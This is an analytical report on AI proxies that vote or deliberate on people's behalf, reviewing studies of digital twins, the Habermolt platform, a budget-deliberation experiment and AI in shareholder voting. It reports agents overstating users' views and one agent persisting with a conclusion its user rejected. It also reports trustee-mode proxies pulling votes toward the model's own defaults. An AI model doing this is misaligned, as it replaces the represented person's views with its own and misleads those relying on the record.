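The researchers compared the models with what they call a bundle rule, which assumes that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, where left-wing volunteers had picked one of Lula's policies over one that was not his, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The models were also right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, a case the bundle rule can't predict. This supports Hidalgo's hope that software could free voters from having to accept a party's whole bundle of policies.

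But the models were given only the volunteers' demographics and declared ideology, and none of their earlier choices. They had learned what a left-wing graduate of a certain age tends to prefer, rather than what a particular graduate prefers. They were also more accurate for left-wing volunteers than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for everyone else. All six models are now long out of date, so the comparison with the party line is more useful than the scores.

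A choice between two options is also the easy case for a proxy. In *Generative AI voting* (2024; final journal version 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras emulated voters in 363 elections, using data from three American national elections and a participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland. They gave a language model each voter's profile, had it fill in a ballot, and counted how often the human and AI ballots agreed when the options were compared two at a time. Agreement was 84.5 per cent in the American elections, 28 per cent on a hypothetical budget ballot in Aarau and 5.7 per cent on the real one. The nurse's 100 points are more like the Aarau ballots than a choice between two candidates.

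Models were also less consistent than people across ballot types. Voters can approve projects, score them or spread points among them, and people's preferences stayed the same across these formats about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 71 to 76 per cent for most of the models. A proxy might therefore support a library on an approval ballot but not on a points ballot. Performance fell most when the models weren't given voters' stated project preferences, and least when they weren't given voters' political interests. An interviewer preparing for a budget vote should therefore ask about specific projects before asking about politics.

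The winning projects matched much better than the ballots did, especially under the method of equal shares, which Aarau used. This method gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project if its supporters' shares can pay for it. This and a similar proportional method reproduced the human result about 70 per cent of the time, well above the usual method of funding the most popular projects until the money runs out. Majumdar and colleagues recommend such methods as a safeguard against AI errors. They explain that the result is stable because cheap projects need few supporters and so tend to win whoever votes. When the researchers removed 80 per cent of the voters, 84 per cent of Aarau's winning projects still won. A result that barely changes without most of the voters will also change little when many proxies are wrong, so a match in the winning projects is little evidence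 that the proxies represented anyone.

The same study looked at people likely to abstain because they had poor digital skills, little interest in politics or little trust in institutions. Models voting in their place restored more of the full-turnout result than models voting in place of random voters, up to 50 per cent more for those with little interest in politics. The people in the study had all voted, which let the researchers check the models against their votes. Real non-voters may differ from them in the traits that keep people from voting.

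### Twins of real individuals

Recent tests give the model far more information about each person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the least favorable results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, in which the people and their twins answered the same questions. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83.

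On average the twins scored 0.748. A model given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629, so a high score on this scale can mean very little. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, also warns that a low average error does not by itself show that a model has captured an individual. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were somewhat better at ranking people against each other, but their average correlation with the real answers was only 0.20, and lower on political questions. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1, the model mainly used in those studies.

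Park and colleagues got much better results from their two-hour interviews, using Claude Opus 5.5. They tested the model on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, after removing questions that overlapped with the information it had been given.

| What the answer was based on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
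| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and her answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because nobody can expect a proxy to be more consistent with a person than she is with herself. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this figure, which here gives 92 per cent. By the same calculation, a program that gave everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent, so it is fairer to say that the interview and survey together took the model two thirds of the way from the most common answer to the person's own consistency. The nurse would not need to talk for two hours. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, the model kept about three quarters of its gain in accuracy over using demographics alone.

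The two projects probably got different results because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, subjects close to those covered in people's interviews and surveys. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new subjects, from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and built their twins largely from personality tests and economic puzzles. Park and colleagues also found that rich personal data gave no advantage in predicting people's behavior in games played for real money. If this explanation is right, the nurse can trust her proxy more on street lighting than on parking charges.

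Even the better twins' attitudes followed their ideology more closely than real people's do. In Park and colleagues' sample, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.38 for the twins and 0.57 for simulations based on demographics. A conservative's proxy might therefore miss that she wants more public money for libraries. The problem is worse in simulated publics. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found that six models given people's demographics missed many of the combinations of answers that real people give. In the main tests, the models covered real respondents less well than a crude program that drew each answer separately from the overall totals. Parties' bundles of positions serve people with unusual combinations of views worst, and these people have the most to gain from a proxy that represents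 them accurately.

### How accurate proxies can reverse a result

Suppose 100 residents vote through proxies on a measure that 60 of them support, and the proxies are 80 per cent accurate. Whether the measure passes depends on which 20 residents' votes the proxies get wrong.

| | Supporters recorded as yes | Opponents recorded as yes | Total yes | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall evenly: 20% of each side | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56 | 80 |
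| Errors lean: 30% of supporters, 5% of opponents | 42 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 44 | 80 |

In the first case, the majority shrinks but survives, because errors that are equally likely on both sides pull the total towards 50 per cent and, apart from chance, cannot push it past. In the second case, the measure fails, although the proxies are just as accurate and a supplier could truthfully advertise the same accuracy figure.

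If the city knew both error rates, it could calculate true support from the recorded votes. Let *m* be the recorded share of yes votes, *a* the share of supporters misrepresented and *b* the share of opponents misrepresented. True support is then (*m* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*), here 0.39 / 0.65, or 60 per cent. But the city would have to ask real people to learn the error rates, which may differ for every measure. It would also be announcing a result that contradicts the recorded votes.

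Proxies often err consistently in one direction. Peng and colleagues' twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better health care for everyone, and more likely to think people can be trusted. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) describes twins that gave cautious answers near the middle of the scale and reported much less distrust of the health system than real people did. A hospital board that consulted such twins would overestimate how satisfied patients are.

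Party choice shows the same pattern. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and had it recommend a party to each. They compared its recommendations with those of a standard formula that measures how far each voter is from each party's position. Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70 per cent of voters, but Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. For most voters, Gemini's choice was at least as close to their views on these three issues as the party they had actually voted for. A voter might gladly accept such a recommendation as advice, but a supporter of Die Linke would have good reason to object if software cast votes the same way.

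Park and colleagues found that their best twins had no meaningful left or right lean across 92 politically divisive questions. On individual questions, however, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about 0.16 standard deviations. Errors in opposite directions cancel out across the 92 questions, so the lack of overall lean doesn't ensure accuracy when a city votes on a single measure.

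### When the proxy is told to act as a trustee

All these tests treat the proxy as a delegate, since they score it against what the person said. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models told to serve the person's long-term interests instead. They used a language model to invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies. Each of four models acted as a delegate by predicting how a given voter would vote, and as a trustee by estimating how much a yes or a no would benefit that voter at different times. A formula then combined the trustee estimates.

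In the simpler version of the formula, each option gets a short-term score and a long-term score, and *w* is the weight on the short term:

value = *w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score

A carbon tax might raise a voter's bills now and benefit her later. Suppose a yes vote scores 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, a no vote scores 60 and 40, and *w* is the weight on the short term. With *w* at 0.8, yes scores 40 overall and no scores 56, so the trustee votes no. With *w* at 0.2, yes scores 70 and no scores 44, so it votes yes. The trustee's vote therefore depends on the value someone chose for *w*, even though nothing about the voter has changed.

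On questions where experts largely agree, putting more weight on the long term generally moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from about 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. On contested questions such as abortion and the minimum wage, this weighting moved votes towards the model's default answer, which it gave without a description of a voter. Agreement with that default rose from 19 to 62 per cent among invented Republicans and fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent, among invented Democrats. Voters earning under $50,000 also moved much further than those earning over $100,000.

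The voters were fictional, so there is no way to check which votes would have served them. On every expert question, the models' default was already the expert position, so it is unclear whether they were weighing evidence or just reverting to their defaults, as they did on abortion. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, changing one instruction switched most Republican votes on contested questions from disagreeing with the model's default to agreeing with it. A mandate should therefore specify the proxy's role, and a supplier that changes that role is changing the mandate.

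### What a matching answer cannot show

Accuracy tests compare a proxy's answers with the person's own, but people give survey answers on subjects they have never thought about. In Park and colleagues' study, people gave a different answer to about one question in five when asked again after two weeks. Some had changed their minds, and others presumably never had a settled view. When a proxy matches an answer that doesn't reflect a settled view, it has predicted only what the person said that day, which is a poor basis for putting a position on record in their name.

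A proxy should sometimes take no position. The nurse told her proxy that she had no view on bus shelters, and a test that forces it to choose cannot show whether it can leave the question blank. Some evidence suggests that models do this poorly. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had a model cast the votes of individual members of the parliament. The model did well overall, scoring 0.79 out of 1 on a common measure of prediction, but it predicted abstentions poorly.

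A person's approval of their proxy is not a reliable substitute for testing it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped write descriptions of themselves for an agent, and the researcher planned to compare the agent's survey answers with the participants' own. According to the paper's title, taking part may lead people to trust such agents too much. One possible reason is that people come to like a description they have spent time correcting.

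Other views are settled but would change with new information. A proxy can match everything the nurse says today and still be wrong about what she would say after reading the accident figures for the bus stop. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tests for this with a method borrowed from deliberative polling, in which researchers survey people before and after they receive balanced information. It gives the same information to people and to simulated people, then compares how much each group's views change. According to the paper, a model can predict fixed opinions very well but fail badly at predicting how opinions change.

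The nurse's city could run a small version of this test before it let proxies deliberate. It would give volunteers and their proxies the same accident figures separately, and check whether both moved their points in the same direction. Even a proxy that passed would only be predicting how the nurse would change their mind, before the nurse had actually done so.

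## Trials in which AI agents deliberated for people

A proxy that predicts survey answers well may still do badly in a discussion, where it has to respond to other people's proposals and compromise. Two projects from 2026 tested agents that deliberated for real people. Habermolt let anyone send an agent into debates on a public website. In a controlled experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 Americans compared being represented by an agent with speaking for themselves.

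### How Habermolt works

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt during a research fellowship. A new user begins by chatting with her agent. The developers instruct the agent to keep the chat casual, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful she says about her values. The agent keeps this information in a single document, its memory, and uses it in every debate. The casual tone probably makes the interview more pleasant, but a user may not notice which of her remarks will later become her political position.

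The agent's questions matter as much as its tone. Low and Duys give the example of a debate on banning social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if the agent has just asked how much she worries about children's mental health, and against it if the agent has just asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The agent looks through the open debates at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges that its memory is good enough to represent her. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, and they forbid hedging or presenting both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent is supposed to write that it has no clear position, which is what the nurse's proxy should have done about bus shelters. A user can also send her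 agent to a particular debate, and the agent interviews her about the topic before it takes part. People who already run their own agent can connect it to the site.

The agents then look for a statement that the group can share. Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements. Debates have no rounds and stay open unless their creator closes them. When a new statement arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of each agent's ranking, and the agent can move it the next time it runs. The winning statement can therefore change while no users are online.

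By the time Low and colleagues wrote their paper in May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 debates in which 159 agents wrote 2,404 opinions. The average was about 15 per agent, far more than most people would write themselves.

### How rankings become a winning statement

Habermolt chooses the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options two at a time. Suppose nine agents in the nurse's city rank three statements, each of which would put one project first:

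| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lighting | Library | Playground |
| 3 | Library | Playground | Lighting |
| 2 | Playground | Lighting | Library |

Lighting beats the library by 6 to 3, the library beats the playground by 7 to 2, and the playground beats lighting by 5 to 4. The majorities form a cycle, so whichever statement wins, most agents prefer one of the others.

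The Schulze method breaks the circle by comparing chains of wins, each only as strong as its weakest win. Lighting beats the library directly with a strength of 6. The only chain from the library to lighting goes through the playground, with wins of 7 and 5, so its strength is 5 and lighting ranks above the library. The chain from lighting to the playground through the library has a strength of 6, while the playground's direct win over lighting has a strength of 5, so lighting also ranks above the playground and wins overall. With three options in a circle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest win. If there is no circle, the option that beats each of the others wins.

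Suppose an agent adds a fourth statement, that the city should make its neighbourhoods better for everyone, and all nine agents rank it second. It beats lighting by 5 to 4, the library by 6 to 3 and the playground by 7 to 2. It wins even though no agent put it first, and the city still doesn't know what to build. Letting a shared second choice win would be a strength if the fourth statement were a real compromise, such as cheaper lights and shorter library hours.

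Low and Duys compare the process on their platform to a popularity contest, which tends to produce bland statements that nobody objects to. Their agents produced such statements even though they were instructed to propose something specific and to rank vague statements low.

Anthis and colleagues had a similar result before their experiment with human participants. They held 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented people drafted rules for governing groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then switched to dividing a budget, where more money for one priority means less for another. Agents that agree on a paragraph within minutes may disagree much more about how to spend money.

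To see whether another method would work better, Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten Habermolt debates. Two small language models judged, for each agent, whether a statement represented that agent's user better than a baseline statement that a single model had written from all the opinions. They also scored how actionable each statement was. A score of 1 meant a pure principle, 4 meant that an official could draft a regulation from the statement, and 5 meant that it already read like legislation.

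| How the statement was produced | Beat the baseline: GPT judge | Beat the baseline: Claude judge | Actionability: GPT judge | Actionability: Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote and ranked statements (Habermolt) | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model wrote it, with instructions to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representative statements tend to be less actionable, because naming an actor or a deadline loses some people's support. That is plausible, but the size of the trade-off depends heavily on which AI model judges the statements. The GPT model rated the specific statements much less representative than Habermolt's, while the Claude model rated them almost as representative and much more useful. No users judged the statements, so it is unclear which model was closer to users' opinions.

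The Schulze method probably didn't cause the vagueness, since the researchers got nearly the same results when they applied a different counting rule to the same rankings. They suggest having a model make the winning statement more specific. But the rewrite could settle details that nobody had ranked, so the agents would need to vote again before a city could treat it as the group's position.

### Opinions that resemble one another

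A statement can be representative only if the opinions behind it belong to the users. As one check, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were. Software turned each opinion into a list of numbers, or vector, that captures roughly what it means. The similarity of two opinions with vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

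Two opinions with the same meaning score close to 1. Opinions in one debate share a subject, so they will score fairly high even when people disagree. The differences between the groups are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

| How the opinion was written | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| By a Habermolt agent, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
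| By a Habermolt agent, after interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a substantial memory. The instruction to open with a clear claim may have encouraged identical openings, but the opinions of agents that users ran elsewhere were just as similar, even though those agents could have different instructions and models. Low and colleagues suspect that language models tend to produce similar opinions on topics like these.

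The comparison with topic interviews is weaker than it looks in the table because it rests on only 33 opinions. People who complete an interview on a topic probably chose it because they have strong or unusual views, and they may have chosen different debates from the ones agents join by themselves. A fair test would interview a random half of the users in each debate. More varied opinions are not necessarily more accurate either, because users of a website like this may agree on a lot.

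Agents with longer memories gave opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others' (the correlation between memory length and similarity was +0.15). The extra material may have covered other subjects. Pages about the nurse's taste in books, for example, would not help her proxy take a position on parking charges. The length of her profile is therefore a poor guide to how well the proxy will represent her.

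### Few users made corrections

Habermolt's main safeguard against misrepresentation is that users can change almost anything their agents do. They can edit an opinion, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the platform then recalculates the winner. Each week, a language model looks for the agent's action most likely to misrepresent the user, and the platform emails the user a link to it. But of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent, only 8 had revised one.

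This could mean that the agents were usually right, or that hardly anyone checked. Low and Duys favour the second explanation, because people have little reason to check what an agent said when the outcome changes nothing. Either way, a city could not treat a resident's silence as approval of everything her agent submitted.

Users made only 15 requests for corrections, about half of them after a one-off email that asked people to review risky actions. Some users wanted weaker claims. One opinion had called AI "essential infrastructure", and the user changed "essential" to "supporting". Such overstatement is not surprising, since the agents' instructions ban hedging. Other users wanted to add a consideration that the agent had left out. One user could not understand the opinion written in their name and asked for a simpler one.

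Rewriting did not always help. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent added the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. In 9 of the 12 exchanges the user eventually saved a new version, in two cases after making substantial changes by hand.

The platform also cannot tell whether someone is correcting an agent's misrepresentation of their views or has changed their mind, perhaps because the debate persuaded them, as deliberation is meant to do. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was. Correcting the agent's memory does not change opinions it has already written from the same misunderstanding, so the user has to find and change each one.

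### Three ways to divide a budget

Habermolt's users chose to join and were not randomly assigned to different ways of taking part. An experiment published in 2026 by Anthis and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, is better suited to comparing an agent with the alternatives. They recruited participants through an online survey panel, with quotas to match the United States population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and, of the 814 people who finished, excluded the 68 who failed an attention check.

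The task closely resembled the nurse's. Participants divided 100 points among four priorities for AI policy. On the economy, for example, the priorities were growth, legal protection for human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other members of the group. Another AI, the policy writer, drafted a budget and revised it after each round.
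- With an agent representative, the participant first gave a short interview. The agent then spoke for them in the same kind of discussion.
- With a single AI, the policy writer interviewed the participant and four invented people, then wrote the budget by itself.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction out of 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the agent representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire people completed after each process. By the same calculation, agents closed about 58 per cent of the gap in the final side-by-side ratings, and only about 40 per cent in ratings given during the processes. All three measures rank the processes in the same order, but the 68 per cent figure is the most favourable to agents.

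Agents did better on procedural justice, meaning how fair people thought the process was. Participants answered five questions about whether the process was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information, and whether they had influenced the outcome. Direct discussion and agents both scored clearly higher than the single AI, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations in favour of direct discussion). People may have found direct discussion slightly fairer, but a large difference is unlikely.

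The single AI also interviewed people about their views, so its lower scores suggest that participants valued having an AI argue specifically for them. Participants whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder for their priorities, were more inclined to prefer agents to direct discussion. This complicates the design of deliberations, because an agent that pleases the person it represents may make it harder for the group to agree. In the study's separate experiment without human participants, less cooperative agents also had more influence on the result.

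#### What people missed

Participants generally thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately and said nothing they would not have said. Many comments were positive, and some people had found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when speaking for themselves. Others felt left out. One wrote of having "no agency in the discussion", even after being interviewed, and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled" by the others.

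The agents' inaccuracy does not seem to explain why people preferred to speak for themselves. When the researchers adjusted for how accurate people thought their agents were, the satisfaction gap hardly changed. This fits Lazar and Manuali's argument that participation has a value that even a perfect proxy could not supply, although people might also have enjoyed typing more than watching.

The study also bears on the worry that people who send a proxy miss the chance to change their minds. Participants divided the 100 points before and after each process, and their allocations shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had represented them. The difference is small but statistically significant. It is more informative than either figure alone, since being asked twice might by itself have changed some answers.

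The small difference of 1.5 points may understate how much less people learn when a proxy deliberates for them. These participants watched the debate on their screens, and the software asked them several times what they thought of it. They had also just discussed the same subject in an interview. The nurse, by contrast, would be at work or asleep while her proxy deliberated.

The direct discussion was also a poor substitute for a town meeting, since the other four speakers were AI agents. Participants split about evenly when asked to compare an agent representative with a discussion among humans, but they had not tried the human discussion. People who have been to a badly run council meeting might answer differently from people who have never been to one. The participants also came from an online survey panel and were used to doing tasks on a screen, so the results may not apply to residents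 who avoid city websites.

### Perceived fairness and legitimacy

The experiment is good evidence against the simple objection that people would find it insulting or unfair for software to speak for them. This matters because residents who think a process is unfair are less likely to accept its results. The experiment is weaker evidence that proxies are legitimate, since legitimacy requires that people who lose a decision have a reason to accept it.

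The budget that the policy writer produced had no effect on any real policy, so participants who disliked it lost nothing, whereas the parent in the nurse's city would still be without a playground. A more demanding test would use the process to allocate real money, then ask the people whose projects lost whether they accepted the result and compare their answers with those of people who lost an ordinary vote.

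People can also be wrong about whether a process was fair. If a city rigged a lottery without anyone noticing, the entrants might rate it highly, but the losers would still have a legitimate complaint. The participants in the experiment saw their agents' messages and the final budget, but they could not tell whether the underlying model systematically favoured some priorities, so their answers about bias could reflect only what they had noticed.

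*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* describes a small study in which people's approval of their agents diverged from the agents' accuracy. Twelve British participants helped to design agents for decisions about household energy. Most came to think that the agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But when people and agents separately answered questions such as when to charge an electric car, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents' answers were more uniform, decisive and abstract than the people's.

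The study calls this process an "overtrust engine" because helping to build an agent made people trust it and kept them from noticing its mistakes. The study had only twelve participants and covered only energy tariffs, so it cannot establish how common the problem is. But few people have settled views on energy tariffs, as with many civic questions, so they may easily mistake a confident answer in their own style for their own opinion.

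Approval still matters in judging a proxy, since a person who rejects what her agent said has good grounds to disown it. A city should ask residents whether they felt fairly represented and, separately, compare a sample of their own decisions with their agents'. If residents were satisfied but the decisions did not match, the city would know that its survey was measuring how persuasive the agents were. There was a hint of this in the experiment, where people who thought of their agents as more humanlike were more inclined to prefer them to direct discussion, although seeming human does not make an agent more accurate.

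### What governments have tried

No government or city is known to have tested AI proxies for individual residents, though a small local trial could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest official experiments use AI to help people take part or to help officials handle the public's submissions.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* finds that the most common uses are analysing submissions, answering questions through chatbots, and translation. Most are pilots or one-off projects, and local governments are leading the way. Its 50 cases are not a representative sample, so other uses may exist. But a fuller OECD account, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, describes existing uses of more autonomous agents in participation as "very limited". Its only mention of agents that citizens own and configure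 is that they might represent citizens in future.

Some official projects are easy to mistake for proxies because they use similar models or language. In July 2025, Washington, DC announced a collaboration with research groups at MIT and Stanford to collect residents' feedback about AI at a public listening session (DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer, *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform*, 2025). Anthis and colleagues cite the platform, Deliberation.io, as an example of AI that facilitates public discussion. In 2021, Chile's Senate helped to organise a three-day online deliberation among 514 people, in which an AI facilitator shared out speaking time and could encourage quiet participants to speak, but did not speak for them.

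Tools that summarise submissions have more influence over which of residents' views officials hear. In Cambridge, England, the city used one to analyse comments on the design of new buildings and streets, and staff estimated that it halved the time they needed. The British government developed another, called Consult, because a consultation with 30,000 responses can take 25 analysts three months. In tests on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult was good at identifying themes but had trouble finding the ones it had missed.

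A summary can therefore misrepresent residents too, but their own words remain on file, so an official or a journalist can compare them with the summary. When a proxy writes the submission, the city's file contains only the proxy's version. The company may still have the nurse's own words in an interview transcript or a memory file.

The two kinds of software could also be used together, with proxies writing comments and an official tool summarising them. An unusual view could then disappear before any official read it, if the proxies made residents' opinions more alike or the tool overlooked rare themes.

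The first city to run an official trial would also face the problem that Low and Duys describe, which is that people don't check their agents when nothing depends on it. In a 2023 OECD survey across its member countries, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Residents who expect the city to ignore them have little reason to read what an agent has told officials on their behalf. A trial in which the city promised to spend a small sum according to the result would probably reveal more about proxies than a much larger consultation that officials could disregard.

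## AI votes in companies and online organisations

Many shareholders do not attend the meetings where companies hold binding votes, and shareholders were appointing proxies long before AI. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets a shareholder appoint someone to vote for her. The appointment lapses after three years unless it sets a longer term, and she can normally revoke it at any time. AI use is also more advanced in company votes than in city government. In 2026 one of the world's largest asset managers began using it to prepare votes at thousands of shareholder meetings.

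### From an investor's savings to a vote

Suppose the nurse keeps her savings in a fund that owns shares in 500 companies. The fund is the legal shareholder, so its manager votes instead of her. Many managers pay a proxy adviser, a firm that studies each proposal and recommends how to vote. The votes attached to the nurse's savings may follow the advice of a company she has never heard of. Andrew Hall writes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that two such firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90 per cent of the market.

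Daly (2026) explains in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* that regulation helped to create this business. In 1988 the US Department of Labor wrote that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them, for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a similar rule for fund managers in 2003. Managers came to believe that they should vote on everything, and buying recommendations was the cheapest way to do it. Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, concedes that the SEC encouraged this by indicating that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing their votes.

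The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, published in December 2026, describes two duties that a manager owes a client when voting on the client's behalf. The duty of care requires the manager to reasonably understand the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. The duty of loyalty requires the manager to disclose all material facts, including conflicts of interest, and to obtain the client's informed consent to those conflicts. But the client is often the fund itself, so a manager can meet both duties without asking the nurse whose money is in the fund for her views. The manager then acts as a trustee for her money and hardly at all as her delegate.

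The new guidance lets managers and clients agree on a narrower arrangement. According to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026), a manager may vote only on certain matters, only for a set period, or not at all. The manager may also vote in the same proportions as other shareholders, or use pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors state preferences or choose from a menu of voting policies. The manager must fully disclose the arrangement, and the client must give informed consent. The nurse's mandate for the city budget has similar limits on subject and date.

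At Vanguard, a large fund manager, the number of investors using such a menu rose from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year. Weighted by money, 38 per cent of their choices went to a policy that follows the company's board and 28 per cent to the fund's own policy. Many investors therefore used the menu to hand the decision to someone else. Individual shareholders can do the same without a fund. *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) describes a programme, approved by the SEC in September 2025, that automatically votes their shares as the board recommends. This is the simplest kind of standing mandate, and it is weak when the vote is about the board's own pay or jobs.

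### What Proxy IQ does and what people decide

In January 2026 J.P. Morgan's asset and wealth management business announced in a memo that it had stopped relying on outside proxy advisers for its American votes. The memo, quoted in The Daily Upside, describes the replacement, Proxy IQ, as "an AI-powered tool" that aggregates and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Private Banker International reports that the tool produces recommendations for portfolio managers. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the bank would complete the change in the first quarter of the year.

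J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) says that its in-house tool "supports" the people who make voting decisions, and that AI helps to assess filings, aggregate data and summarise research. The company's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) contain the rules for those decisions. This is a more modest use of AI than Hall described in writing that the bank had "mass-deployed AI voting for $7 trillion in assets". The $7 trillion covers all client assets, including bonds and cash, which carry no vote at an annual meeting.

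| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Analyse US filings, summarise research and recommend votes | Proxy IQ and related in-house tools |
| Write the rules that fix the vote on routine proposals | Regional committees, with advice from investment staff |
| Depart from one of those rules | A human administrator, who reviews the investment team's reasons and may refer the case to a committee |
| Decide on executive pay, mergers, contested boards, and environmental and social proposals | The administrator or the portfolio managers, case by case |
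| Process the voting instructions | Outside voting services |
| Vote where the bank has a serious conflict of interest | Often an outside service, using its own judgement |

People therefore keep the authority to decide, and different portfolio managers may vote their clients' shares in opposite directions. The outside firms still vote for some of the bank's index funds, and the bank's staff may read their research on companies outside the United States.

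Formal authority can mean little if the people who hold it have no time to use it. In 2025, before the change was complete, the bank voted on 100,672 proposals and had 31 stewardship specialists, or more than 3,000 proposals per specialist, although portfolio managers and analysts share the work. Someone with that workload will often have to trust a summary. Assessing how far Proxy IQ determines the bank's votes would require knowing how often people reject its recommendations, and whether they read the original proposal before they accept one.

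American regulators accept this use of AI within limits. Daly said in January that managers could use it to help them decide, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). The SEC's chairman said in December that managers remain responsible for their votes when they take advice from proxy firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). The same presumably applies when the advice comes from software.

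Proxy IQ advises a bank on how to vote on behalf of its funds. It does not take the nurse's beliefs into account, so it is not an AI proxy for her.

### A representative for each investor

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each investor in a fund have an AI representative, which would learn her preferences and predict her vote on every proposal. The system is meant for people who will not study hundreds of proposals a year and who find that none of the preset voting policies on offer suits them. For example, someone might support climate measures in general but make an exception for the industry she works in.

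The representative would start from background questions and specific policy questions, including open-ended ones that bring out her reasons. It would ask again from time to time, especially when the fund expects votes on a new theme. For each proposal, a language model then estimates a probability *p* that she would vote yes. The fund adds up the estimates, weighting each by the investor's share *v* of the money in the fund:

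support = *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*p*ₙ

Suppose the fund has three investors. The nurse has $10,000 in it and a neighbour has $30,000, and each is 90 per cent likely to vote yes. A dentist has $60,000 and is 40 per cent likely to vote yes. Support is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 60 per cent. Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each prediction to a yes or a no before adding. The dentist then counts as a no, and support falls to 40 per cent. If the fund casts all its shares with the majority, rounding changes its vote from yes to no.

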